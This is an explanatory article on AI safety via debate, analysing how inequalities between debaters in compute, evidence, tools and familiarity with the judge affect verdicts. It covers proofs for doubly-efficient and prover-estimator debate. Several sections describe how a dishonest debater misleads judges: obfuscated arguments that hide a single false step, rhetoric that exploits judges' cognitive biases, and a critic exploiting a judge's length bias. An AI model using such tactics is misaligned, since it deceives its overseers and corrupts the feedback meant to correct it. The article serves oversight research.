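# Debate protocols when one debater has far more compute or evidence access

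## Debate protocols and the ways two debaters can be unequal

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. A debate protocol is the set of rules for this contest. Researchers classify debate as a scalable oversight method. Such methods aim to provide reliable feedback on systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors.

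Most arguments for trusting a debate's verdict depend on the two debaters having about equal ability. Real systems can differ in computing power, in the documents and tools they have, and in how well they know the judge. If they do, how much anyone should trust the verdict depends on which debater was arguing for the truth.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the original scheme at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who wins, following an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so neither agent benefits from letting the other's mistake pass. The verdict is the training reward. After training, a user can take an agent's opening answer and skip the debate.

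A single AI system trained on a judge's approval learns to say whatever convinces the judge, true or not. An opponent that benefits from exposing errors changes this, provided it can find the errors and make the judge see them. The proposal therefore depends on the central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, the authors hoped, both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. They treated the claim as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. In the 2018 version, the agents may defend the same answer. Most later experiments assign the sides, and the literature calls the debater with the correct answer honest and its opponent dishonest, whatever either system "believes".

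A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument down to something the judge can check. One of the paper's examples is counting the prime numbers in a huge range, with a judge who can add, subtract and test whether a single number is prime. Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it the same way, and they continue until they reach a single number, which the judge can test.

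For example, suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She says four are below 8, which is right, and three are from 8 to 15, which is one too many, so Bob picks the upper half. She then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob again picks the upper half. She claims one prime in the pair 12 and 13 and one in the pair 14 and 15. Bob picks the second pair, and Alice has to say that 15 is prime. Bob challenges this, the judge divides 15 by 3, and Bob wins.

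Bob won because he knew at every step which half was false. If he had been unable to count primes and had picked halves at random, he would have had a one in sixteen chance of reaching 15. On any other path, Alice would end up defending only true statements, the judge would check a number she was right about, and her false total would stand even though the judge made no error. For a range of 2ⁿ numbers, Bob's chance of success by guessing would be one in 2ⁿ.

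The paper's main theorem avoids the problem of unequal computing power by assuming that both debaters have unlimited amounts of it. If they also play perfectly, a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) calculation can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

Early, informal evidence suggests that the honest debater has an advantage. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, describes a game staff played in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. The honest player tended to win. Because a detailed lie takes effort to construct, the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to keep the game fair to the liar. A dishonest debater's extra resources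 would have to outweigh the honest debater's advantage to change the verdict.

### Where evenness enters, and how it gets lost

Irving and colleagues stated that debaters need to be roughly matched, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob couldn't expose. They thought this was easy to arrange through self-play, in which one model trains against itself and both debaters run on the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour). Later work kept this assumption; for example, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) defines debate as a contest between "equally-capable" experts.

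Debaters can be unequal even when they share the same weights. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a single Google DeepMind model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker, fixed model as judge. In preliminary runs with no word limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards length. The two players had equal resources, but the critic's role made it easier to win the judge's vote. Limits of up to 150 words per critique restored the balance, though they made the critic's explanations somewhat less clear.

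Unequal roles are nonetheless becoming more common, for good reasons. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a prover propose and defend a solution while a critic looks for flaws. In its running example, the prover writes a large code change and the critic reviews it, and they narrow the dispute until the judge only has to check which version of a library is in use. The two need not be the same model, and a developer might well pair a prover that is expensive to run with a cheaper critic.

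Two copies of the same model can also be unequal. One may draft sixteen arguments and submit the most persuasive (best-of-N sampling), while the other submits its first attempt. One may search for longer, have access to more of the relevant documents, or run code. Only one of them may have trained against this particular judge.

### The debater gap and the judge gap

A debater gap is a difference in resources between the two debaters, and a judge gap is a difference in ability or information between the debaters and the judge. Debate is meant to bridge the judge gap, so a large judge gap is not necessarily harmful.

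The game of Go, which Irving and colleagues use as an analogy, shows the difference between the judge gap and the debater gap. Suppose the question is whether a certain board position is a win for Black, and two copies of a superhuman program settle it by playing the position out. A novice who knows the rules can count the score at the end and learn the answer, even though the judge gap is enormous, because the debater gap is zero. But if a club player takes over Black, whose position is in fact winning, White wins. The novice then counts the score correctly and still reaches the wrong conclusion, as would a better judge of final scores.

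Nearly all experiments vary the gap between the debaters and the judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked questions about stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. Debate raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48% to 76%, and that of human judges from 60% to 88%. Both debaters were copies of the same model and had read the same story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, objected that superhuman systems will differ from people in skill as well as information. They added mathematics, coding and logic tasks on which everyone sees the same material but the judge can be a weaker model, so the gap is still between the debaters and the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a 2026 comparison of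 human and AI judges, keeps the debater the same and changes only the judge.

A critic's ability relative to the judge matters as well as its ability relative to the prover. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a stronger debating model with a weaker judge on code and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and adding the critic produced no measurable improvement. A weak critic can therefore miss the prover's errors and also fail to give the judge any information it lacks.

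### Four kinds of inequality, and whom they favour

Debaters can be unequal in compute or skill, in evidence or context, in tools, and in familiarity with the judge. The effect of each inequality depends on whether the advantage goes to the honest debater, to the dishonest debater, or to either at random.

An advantage for the honest debater does not harm the verdict. A stronger case for the correct answer does not change a verdict the judge would have gotten right with equal debaters, and it may correct one the judge would have gotten wrong. But nobody can give the honest debater the extra resources without already knowing the correct answer.

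Giving one debater an advantage at random lowers the judge's accuracy on average. Suppose a judge picks the correct answer 80% of the time when the debaters are equal, which is odds of four to one, and extra resources multiply either debater's odds of winning by four. When the honest debater has them, the odds become sixteen to one and the judge is right 94% of the time. When the dishonest debater has them, the odds are even and the judge is right half the time. The average is 72%, lower than the original 80%, because a judge who is already mostly right gains less accuracy from a stronger honest debater than they lose from a stronger dishonest one.

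**Compute or skill.** One debater is a more capable model, or spends more computation on its arguments, as Alice does when Bob cannot count primes. If a coin flip assigns the sides, the advantage falls at random. If the prover chooses its own answer, a more capable prover will more often be right, and most of the time its strength does no harm. The danger sits in the remaining cases, where a strong prover defends a wrong answer against a critic that could not have worked out the right one. (Equal skill is no complete protection either: in an obfuscated argument, a false case broken into steps, both sides know that a flaw exists and neither can afford to find it.)

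Debaters are unequal in **evidence or context** when one holds documents or data that the other lacks and can't make up for by thinking more. Irving and colleagues remark that it is pointless to debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, express the usual hope that the party on the right side will generally have more and better arguments. This seems reasonable for facts open to both sides, but much less so for facts that one side controls. In their example of a buyer choosing between two vendors, each vendor presumably knows the defects of its own product best, and the one with the worse product has more to leave out, which gives the dishonest side an advantage when there is something to hide.

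Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, treat tool use as a separate kind of asymmetry and gave some debating models a calculator that the judge did not have. This created a gap between the debaters and the judge; a gap between the debaters would require giving a calculator to only one of them. Tools probably favour the truth when the judge can see and trust their output, since a calculator's result will contradict a false sum. When a debater uses them privately, they work more like extra skill and help whichever side has them. For example, a critic that cannot run a program has to trace it by hand to dispute what the prover says it does.

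One debater may know better what persuades the judge, through training on the judge's past verdicts or knowledge of common human biases. This advantage need not have anything to do with the question being debated. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave both sides of a detective puzzle the same facts and rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias, for example by adding needless jargon or length. Across 369 human judges, the rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that had it, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure measures the effect of rhetoric selected to work, but it is still direct evidence of an advantage that either side can use.

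### Consultancy: an opponent with nothing

The most extreme inequality between debaters is consultancy, where one side has no resources at all. A single consultant argues for an answer, the judge can usually ask questions, and nobody argues back. Debate experiments use consultancy as their standard comparison condition. Khan and colleagues write a debate as (D₁, D₂, J), for two debaters and a judge, and a consultancy as (D, –, J), with no opponent. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of training on human approval, and made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses its own answer, so it never has to argue for one it believes is wrong. Judges generally do worse with an assigned consultant than with two debaters.

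A lopsided debate may be more misleading than consultancy in one respect, because a judge who watches a weak critic fail may conclude that the claim has survived a serious challenge. In consultancy, the judge can see that nobody has challenged the claim.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues offer a measure of how far a debate has moved in this direction. They compare how strongly the judge believes an agent when it argues for the true answer and when it argues for the false one, and give 0.8 and 0.6 as an example. If identical debaters speak simultaneously, the two numbers must add up to 1, because swapping the sides produces the same transcript. A total of 1.4 means that the agent wins more than its share across the two sides. The judge still believes the agent more when it argues for the true answer, so training on the verdicts could push it towards honesty. But the verdicts are poor answers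 to the question, because the judge leans towards the false answer whenever the agent argues for it.

### Completeness and soundness

A debate protocol needs two properties, named after terms from the theory of computation. Completeness means that a correct claim wins when it is defended honestly, and soundness means that a false claim loses when it is opposed honestly. A dishonest debater that is much stronger than the honest one can break completeness as the critic, by talking the judge out of a true claim, or soundness as the prover, by convincing the judge of a false one.

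*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the judge, called the verifier in its proofs, to accept a correct claim with probability at least c > 1/2 and a false claim with probability at most s < 1/2. Running the debate enough times and taking the majority verdict can then make the chance of error as small as desired. Without that separation, repetition can't be relied on to reduce error. For example, if a gap between the debaters leaves the honest side with a 40% chance of winning each independent run, more runs make a wrong majority verdict more likely.

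Their definition also gives the honest debater a time limit but requires the guarantee to hold against a dishonest opponent with no limit. Earlier proofs gave both debaters unlimited computation. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors point out that this left open whether dishonesty gains an advantage when computation is limited.

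## Proofs that an honest debater can beat one with far more compute

### Unlimited debaters and PSPACE

The 2018 PSPACE theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. To prove it, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They then asked which yes-or-no problems this judge could settle by watching two perfect players.

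Which problems the judge can settle depends on the number of turns. Alone, the judge can settle the problems in P, which a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. If one debater may offer evidence, the judge can settle the problems in NP, where every correct "yes" has a proof that is quick to check, such as a completed sudoku grid. If Alice speaks and Bob replies, "yes" is the right answer when Alice has a statement x that the judge accepts whatever reply y Bob gives. This is written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where q is the question and H is the judge's verdict. Each extra turn adds another "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀).

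When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. The proof is short because complexity theorists already knew that alternating formulas of this kind can express all of them. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves, and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps.

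Assuming unlimited computing power sets aside any gap between the debaters, and it also hides how much computation it takes to find a good move. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to count primes himself to know which half to challenge. For numbers of up to n bits, the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. With 200-bit numbers that is about 10³⁰ steps, although the debate lasts only 200 rounds and the judge's part stays easy. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the serious obstacle for real debaters, because finding the flawed part of an argument can take far more computation than making the argument up.

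### Obfuscated arguments

A dishonest debater can exploit that difference. Barnes and Christiano (2020) reported in *Debate update* on experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. The dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, in which both sides knew the conclusion was false but neither could find the faulty step.

Their simplest illustration uses factoring. A computer can quickly show that a large number is composite without finding any of its factors. For example, if p is an odd prime, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13.

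Suppose a dishonest prover claims that a number N is prime, when it is actually the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. The prover divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that each interval contains no factor of N. The reasoning is valid, since N would be prime if all these claims were true. The critic knows from a quick primality test that N is composite, so at least one claim must be false. But to identify a false claim, the critic would have to locate a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. The prover doesn't know where the factors are either, but can make the argument anyway. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains, the critic can only check every interval, because at most two of them contain a factor.

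The example depends on factoring being hard, and for numbers of this size it still is. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit number. Ivezic (2026) writes in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that RSA-2048, the 2,048-bit number in Barnes and Christiano's version, is still out of reach for classical computers. In November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that AI companies might hold unpublished results in cryptography but rejected rumours of a practical, fast factoring method (EconoTimes, *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method*, 2026).

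A fast factoring method would remove this example but not the problem, because the same trick works in ordinary logic. To defend a false claim F, the prover picks a statement A that both debaters think is about 50% likely to be true. It then argues that A is true and that A implies F. Since F is false, exactly one of these claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The prover can defend each claim in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time, and exactly one of the four resulting claims will be false. After 20 rounds of splitting, there are about a million final claims, one of them false. If the debate follows a single branch, the prover writes only 20 splits, while a critic that guesses at each one has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the error.

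Barnes and Christiano doubted that a dishonest debater could win with an argument based on factoring, because the honest debater might persuade the judge to distrust that style of argument. They found nothing in the physics arguments that would let the honest debater do this. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest critic can always claim that one contains an error somewhere. A judge who believes this critic will reject true claims, so completeness fails, but a judge who demands to see the exact error will accept obfuscated arguments, so soundness fails.

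The debaters in these examples have equal compute, and the honest one still loses because its task is so much harder. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited compute can establish only what they could verify with that compute. In complexity theory terms, this reduces debate from PSPACE to the much smaller class MA, where a true claim has a proof of reasonable length that a fast algorithm can check using some random choices.

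### Doubly-efficient debate

Within that limit, the honest debater can beat an opponent with any amount of compute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved this in a 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate. Their proof starts with a procedure M that everyone has in advance, which may be a computer program or a list of written instructions. M takes T steps to run, and some steps consult an oracle, which represents human judgement or outside data such as search results. Alice claims that M's answer is "yes", and Bob disputes it.

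The name refers to two kinds of efficiency. The honest debater must run in polynomial time, and the protocols require close to the same compute as simply running M. The verifier must do far less work than that, and ideally ask the oracle only a constant number of questions, however large T is. The debaters can consult the oracle as often as they like, because in practice they would be predicting what a person would say, and only the verifier's questions go to real people.

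A single honest strategy must work against every possible opponent, so the honest debater doesn't have to anticipate the opponent's moves or match its effort.

**The halving protocol** resembles the prime-counting debate. Alice states the full contents of the machine's memory halfway through the run. Bob says whether the error lies in the first or second half, and Alice then states the memory contents at the midpoint of that half. They continue until they disagree about a single step, which the verifier checks. The debate takes 20 rounds for a run of about a million steps.

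Bob lacked the compute to find the error in the prime-counting debate, but here he has enough. He runs M from the start of the disputed stretch to its midpoint and compares the result with Alice's. He computes half the run in the first round, a quarter in the second and so on, for a total of no more than one full run. The method is the same as in 2018, but it now applies only to computations short enough for a debater to carry out.

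**Cross-examination** lets a debater or the verifier question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how OpenAI researchers developed the idea during their debate research in 2019. It was originally meant to stop a debater from changing what an earlier statement meant, by letting the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that had not seen the later debate. With language models, this only requires deleting the later messages from the model's context.

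In the version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the verifier may also read selected parts of a transcript. The protocol then has three moves:

1. Alice writes out every step of M's run.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The verifier reads that step and the earlier entries it depends on, and checks it, asking the oracle at most once.

If Alice is honest, every step in her transcript is correct, so Bob loses whichever step he names, even with a trillion times more compute. If Alice is dishonest, her final answer is wrong, so her transcript must differ from a correct run of M at some step. Bob runs M himself and names the first step where the two differ. Each debater needs about T log T basic operations, because keeping track of the position in a run of T steps takes about log T operations per step. For a million steps, that is around 20 million operations, however much compute the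 opponent has.

This also deals with the factoring trick. If M is a fast primality test, Alice's transcript is short and Bob can find her error. If M checks every possible factor, Alice can't complete her case because she would have to write out more steps than any computer could.

When debaters have unlimited compute, cross-examination can reduce the judge's work further. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE by reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, or around 20 bits for a million-bit input. They left open whether this holds for debaters with limited compute.

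Extra compute can also help a prover look for an answer. In another version of the protocol, Alice first produces a solution, such as a plan or a pair of factors, and M is the procedure for checking it. Even if Alice spent years searching, Bob only has to run the check. However, a less capable honest prover cannot win with a true claim if it cannot find the solution that proves it.

### When human judgement varies

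Human judgement on the same question can vary. If 100 people assess whether a study has a clear methodological flaw, perhaps 75 will say it does. The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore allows a stochastic oracle, which answers each question "yes" with some fixed probability. Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn, where M is a written plan whose steps include excluding studies with clear flaws.

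At each step, Alice now states the probability that a person would say "yes". To draw an answer, each debater then supplies a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers, keep only the fractional part, and record "yes" if it is no greater than Alice's stated probability. As long as one debater chooses at random, the result is random, so the other can't use extra compute to rig the draw. Bob may stop at any step and dispute Alice's probability. The verifier then asks the oracle that question many times and compares the share of "yes" answers with her figure. If Bob never objects, the last recorded answer decides the debate.

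Alice could still cheat by misstating every probability slightly. The theorem limits the effect of these errors with a Lipschitz constant, K, which measures how sensitive M is to them. If no oracle probability changes by more than δ, the probability that M answers "yes" must change by less than Kδ.

Suppose M answers "yes" only if a million separate judgements all come out "yes". Lowering each judgement's probability of "yes" from 1 to 0.999999 reduces the chance of a final "yes" from 100% to 37%, so K is more than 600,000. If M instead takes a majority vote of a large panel whose members each say "yes" with probability 0.75, those probabilities have to fall by about 0.25 before the result changes, so K is about 4.

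The verifier in this protocol accepts a correct claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. Taking the majority verdict of 101 independent runs would cut the chance of error to about 2%. The table lists the resources each of the three protocols needs, leaving out constant factors. S is the amount of memory M uses, and l is the length of one question to the oracle.

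| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Verifier's time | Verifier's questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | T log T | S log T | constant |
| Cross-examination | T log T | l log T | constant |
| Stochastic oracle, with cross-examination | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

The stochastic version saves human effort only if K is well below the square root of T, which is 1,000 for a million-step procedure. The constants this comparison omits also matter, since with K = 1 the published protocol calls for about 20 million human answers to settle one disputed step. Such proofs rarely try to keep constants small, and the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked in the proof assistant Lean 4 uses different ones. The theorem establishes that the number of judgements need not grow with T, but not that the number is practical.

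### What the guarantee assumes

This guarantee requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a "significant sacrifice" in their later paper on prover-estimator debate. For example, a model proposing a large code change would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

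For some tasks the full argument may be too long to write. A model may have learned shortcuts from its training data that solve a problem in a million steps, none of which a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* accepts that a version made of human-checkable steps should exist and be only polynomially longer. But if the length is squared, a million steps become a trillion. Expanding only the disputed steps would avoid this length, but it brings back obfuscated arguments, because the prover can fill its short version with claims that neither side can evaluate. Li and colleagues describe a similar problem for arguments that branch into q sub-claims at each of d levels. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement, but the debaters' work would grow as q^d, which Li and colleagues call infeasible in most cases.

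The theorems also assume that both debaters have the same oracle. If a step depends on a document that only Alice has, Bob cannot rerun it or check whether she reported it correctly, so the guarantee does not cover unequal evidence. It also does not cover unequal knowledge of the judge, because the theorems assume that both debaters can predict the verifier's answer to any question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that this assumption may overestimate what AI systems can do, and they leave open what happens when the debaters' predictions are only approximately right.

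The oracle's answers also define what is correct, so in the theorems a person never misjudges a step. Without that assumption, a large compute advantage could become dangerous again. If people would wrongly reject one correct step in 10,000, an honest transcript of a million steps would contain about 100 such steps. A dishonest critic with enough compute to predict the judge's mistakes could point to one of those steps and win.

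In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied debaters that have to learn what the judge accepts. They found cases where two opposing debaters could not learn the right answers at all, while two cooperating debaters could, after a constant number of mistakes. They also showed that a few wrong verdicts can lead to many more wrong answers.

### A critic that cannot afford the check

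The honest debater also needs enough compute for about T log T operations. Suppose a false claim rests on a million steps, all of which must hold, and exactly one is wrong. A critic that can rerun the whole argument will find the error, but one that can make only 10,000 checks and has no idea where to look can do no better than pick steps at random, which gives it a 1% chance. It would need 500,000 checks for an even chance.

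A better protocol could not make this critic reliable unless the critic had another source of information about the steps. Li and colleagues proved a limit for cases where asking the oracle is the only way to learn whether a step is right. If an argument has a million steps and all of them must hold, a checker with 10,000 questions can be at most one percentage point more likely to accept a true argument than a false one. This holds even if the critic and the judge pool their questions, see the entire argument, and choose each question based on earlier answers. A real critic may have other clues, such as an experienced programmer's knowledge of where bugs tend to occur.

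Checks are much more likely to find an error if the argument is robust. If at least 100 of the million steps must be wrong for the conclusion to be false, the same 10,000 random checks would find an error in an argument for a false conclusion at least 63% of the time. Prover-estimator debate builds on this by requiring arguments that small errors cannot overturn.

A critic's failure to find the error may also go unnoticed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that, after training, users trust the prover's answer whenever the critic raises no objection, with no person checking. A critic with a 1% chance of finding the flaw would raise no objection to about 99% of such false claims, and users would trust them as they would true ones.

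The winner therefore depends on whether the honest side has enough compute to do its own part of the check, not on the ratio between the two sides' compute. A critic that can rerun the million-step argument defeats a dishonest prover with a trillion times its resources. But if the critic can check only 10,000 steps, it loses 99% of the time, even to a prover with about a hundred times its compute, barely enough to write the argument out. An honest prover must likewise be able to write out all million steps. Once the honest side has enough compute for its part, more compute gives the dishonest side no advantage, as long as the theorem's assumptions about evidence and the judge hold.

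## Proofs about how much compute the critic needs

In the doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the critic must be able to rerun the prover's whole argument. Two later protocols relax this requirement by accepting only robust arguments, but they differ in how much compute the critic still needs when the prover is more powerful.

### Prover-estimator debate

Obfuscated arguments defeat a critic that has to find the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, the critic only has to say how likely each of the prover's sub-claims is to be true, and the prover has to find a mistake in those estimates. The critic's role is therefore called the estimator. With Alice as prover and Bob as estimator, the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues runs like this:

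1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is "yes". The protocol draws "yes" or "no" at random with that probability, and Alice earns a small payment if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the claim into q sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how the answer to one depends on the answers to others.
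4. The protocol works out what these new estimates imply for the current claim. If they differ from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If they differ in the other direction, she loses.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, which becomes the current claim, and they return to step 2.
6. After d levels of splitting, the judge answers the last sub-claim directly. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's estimate was from the judge's answer, and whether she named the right direction.

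Bob's payoff is the negative of Alice's total. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, where ρ is a limit on how fragile Alice's argument may be. With ρ = 4 and a single split, the opening payoff is worth up to 1/16, the consistency check up to 1/4 and the judge's answer up to 1.

A dishonest prover gains nothing from the factoring trick under these rules. Suppose N is the product of two secret primes, and Alice claims that N is prime because none of 100 intervals up to its square root contains a factor. Exactly one interval does. Bob knows only that N is composite, so he gives her main claim a probability of zero. He then says that exactly one of the 100 sub-claims is false and that each is equally likely to be false, so each has a 99% chance of being true.

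These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the consistency check. Suppose the debate stops there and the judge learns the truth about one interval of her choice. If she says Bob's estimate is too high, she has a 1% chance of gaining 0.99 and a 99% chance of losing 0.01. Her average gain is zero, so Bob is protected even though he doesn't know where the factor is.

### An honest prover against an estimator of any size

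An honest Alice can win against an estimator, Bob, who has unlimited compute. Suppose her claim is true, her argument meets the limit of ρ = 4, and there is one split. If Bob were honest, she would earn 1/16. Instead, he gives her claim only a 20% chance of being true, which cuts her expected opening payment by 0.05.

If Bob now estimates the sub-claims accurately, they imply that the main claim is certainly true, which is 80 percentage points above his estimate of 20%. At a stake of 1/4, that gap earns Alice 0.2. If he distorts the sub-claim estimates to match his 20%, the limit on fragility means that at least one must be wrong by 20 points or more. Alice picks that sub-claim, the judge answers it, and at a stake of 1 she again earns at least 0.2. Bob has given up 0.2 to deny her 0.05. More compute cannot help him, because his estimates must be inconsistent with each other or differ from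 the judge's answer.

For this to work, Alice must be able to answer every sub-claim that could come up and must find a way to split the question that stays within the limit at every level. If both conditions hold, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.

### Stability and the correction of July 2026

Stability limits how fragile an argument can be. It requires that if each of Bob's estimates is within ε of the truth, the probability they imply for the main claim is off by at most ρε, so a lower ρ means a more robust argument.

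The June 2025 version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper instead defined this by limiting errors in conditional probabilities (the chance that a sub-claim is true given the answers to earlier ones). Chen, Li and Xun, who joined as authors, found that this definition made the main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects the error by using each sub-claim's overall probability.

For example, suppose a conclusion holds if most of 99 papers support it, and 66 do. Bob gives each of the 66 a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least 17 being wrong, enough to overturn the majority, would be about 1 in 5,000. But Bob could say that the errors come in batches: 39% of the time, a random group of 17 papers is wrong together. Each paper still has a 10% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion now has a 39% chance of being false. The original definition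 didn't cover linked errors like these, because once a few papers in a batch turn out to be wrong, the chance that another is wrong rises far above 10%. The corrected definition does cover them, and under it this argument has a ρ of about 4.

The factoring example shows what goes wrong without stability. Suppose N is prime, and Alice honestly claims that none of the 100 intervals contains a factor. A dishonest Bob can again assign a probability of zero to her main claim and 99% to the sub-claim for each interval. Alice knows every sub-claim is true, but she earns only 0.01 by pointing to one. With stakes set for ρ = 4, a robust argument for a true claim would have earned her at least 1/16, or about 0.06. An argument in which all q sub-claims must hold has a ρ of q, which is 100 here.

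The protocol therefore gives up some true claims in order to reject false ones. Alice's true argument about N looks the same as her false one, so the rules treat them the same way. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors consider this acceptable for questions that rest on human judgement, where a conclusion that depends on every detail deserves suspicion anyway. They compare it to how medical and scientific reviewers sometimes drop one study at a time to see if the conclusion changes. For a code change, Alice could supply enough overlapping tests that the code would probably be right even if some tests were poor evidence. They suggest having a computer check mathematical proofs separately, because proofs usually depend on every step.

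It is still unknown whether enough real questions have stable arguments, as Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) acknowledged in *Prover-Estimator Debate* when they announced the first version. In the comments, Beth Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments in 2020, praised the technical work but thought it should not much change anyone's view of how serious the problem is. She had always seen the difficulty as completeness, because a protocol can be sound simply by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. She also pointed out that the stability condition ruled out any argument in which errors accumulate. The corrected version is more flexible on this point because it allows a larger ρ, but each increase in ρ shrinks both the honest prover's guaranteed payoff and the difference between honest and dishonest play that training has to detect.

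### What an honest estimator needs

An honest Bob doesn't have the same protection against a stronger Alice. The theorem guarantees that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff. But this Bob needs more compute than she does and must be able to query her strategy.

The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting a set of estimates, which at first treat every combination of answers as equally likely. If some simple test that consults Alice can distinguish the estimates from the truth, the construction shifts them in the direction the test indicates. After a limited number of corrections, no such test works much better than chance, so Alice can't expect to gain much by pointing out errors.

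The finished Bob is a circuit, a fixed network of simple operations called gates, and any gate may query Alice. Its size is at most on the order of

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²

where n is the length of the question in bits. The margin η is how much extra a prover might earn on average because Bob's estimates are imperfect. If Alice answers a fraction c of questions correctly, she earns less than c/ρ^(d+1) + η. The term 2^(3q) arises because q sub-claims have 2^q possible combinations of true and false. The number of corrections, the work for each correction and the length of Bob's final list of probabilities all grow with that number.

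If q = 3, d = 3 and ρ = 4, an honest prover earns at least 1/256. A prover that is always wrong earns less than η, so η must be below 1/256 to guarantee that the honest prover earns more. The bound is then 3 × 512 × 9 × 65,536 × n, or about 9 × 10⁸ times n. For a 1,000-bit question, this is about 10¹² gates, each of which may query Alice.

With three sub-claims, ρ can never exceed 3, and using 3 as its limit lowers the factor to about 9 × 10⁷. Under the published proof, guaranteeing that training ends with a prover that is wrong on fewer than 5% of questions would mean setting η a hundred times lower, which multiplies the size by 10,000.

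These figures are upper bounds from a proof and leave out constant factors, so they do not show that a real estimator would need this much compute. A much smaller one might work as well, but Brown-Cohen and his co-authors leave open how small it could be. They describe Bob's extra compute as slight because, with q fixed, it grows only polynomially with the length of the question. It also doesn't depend on how many weights Alice's neural network has, except through the compute needed to query her.

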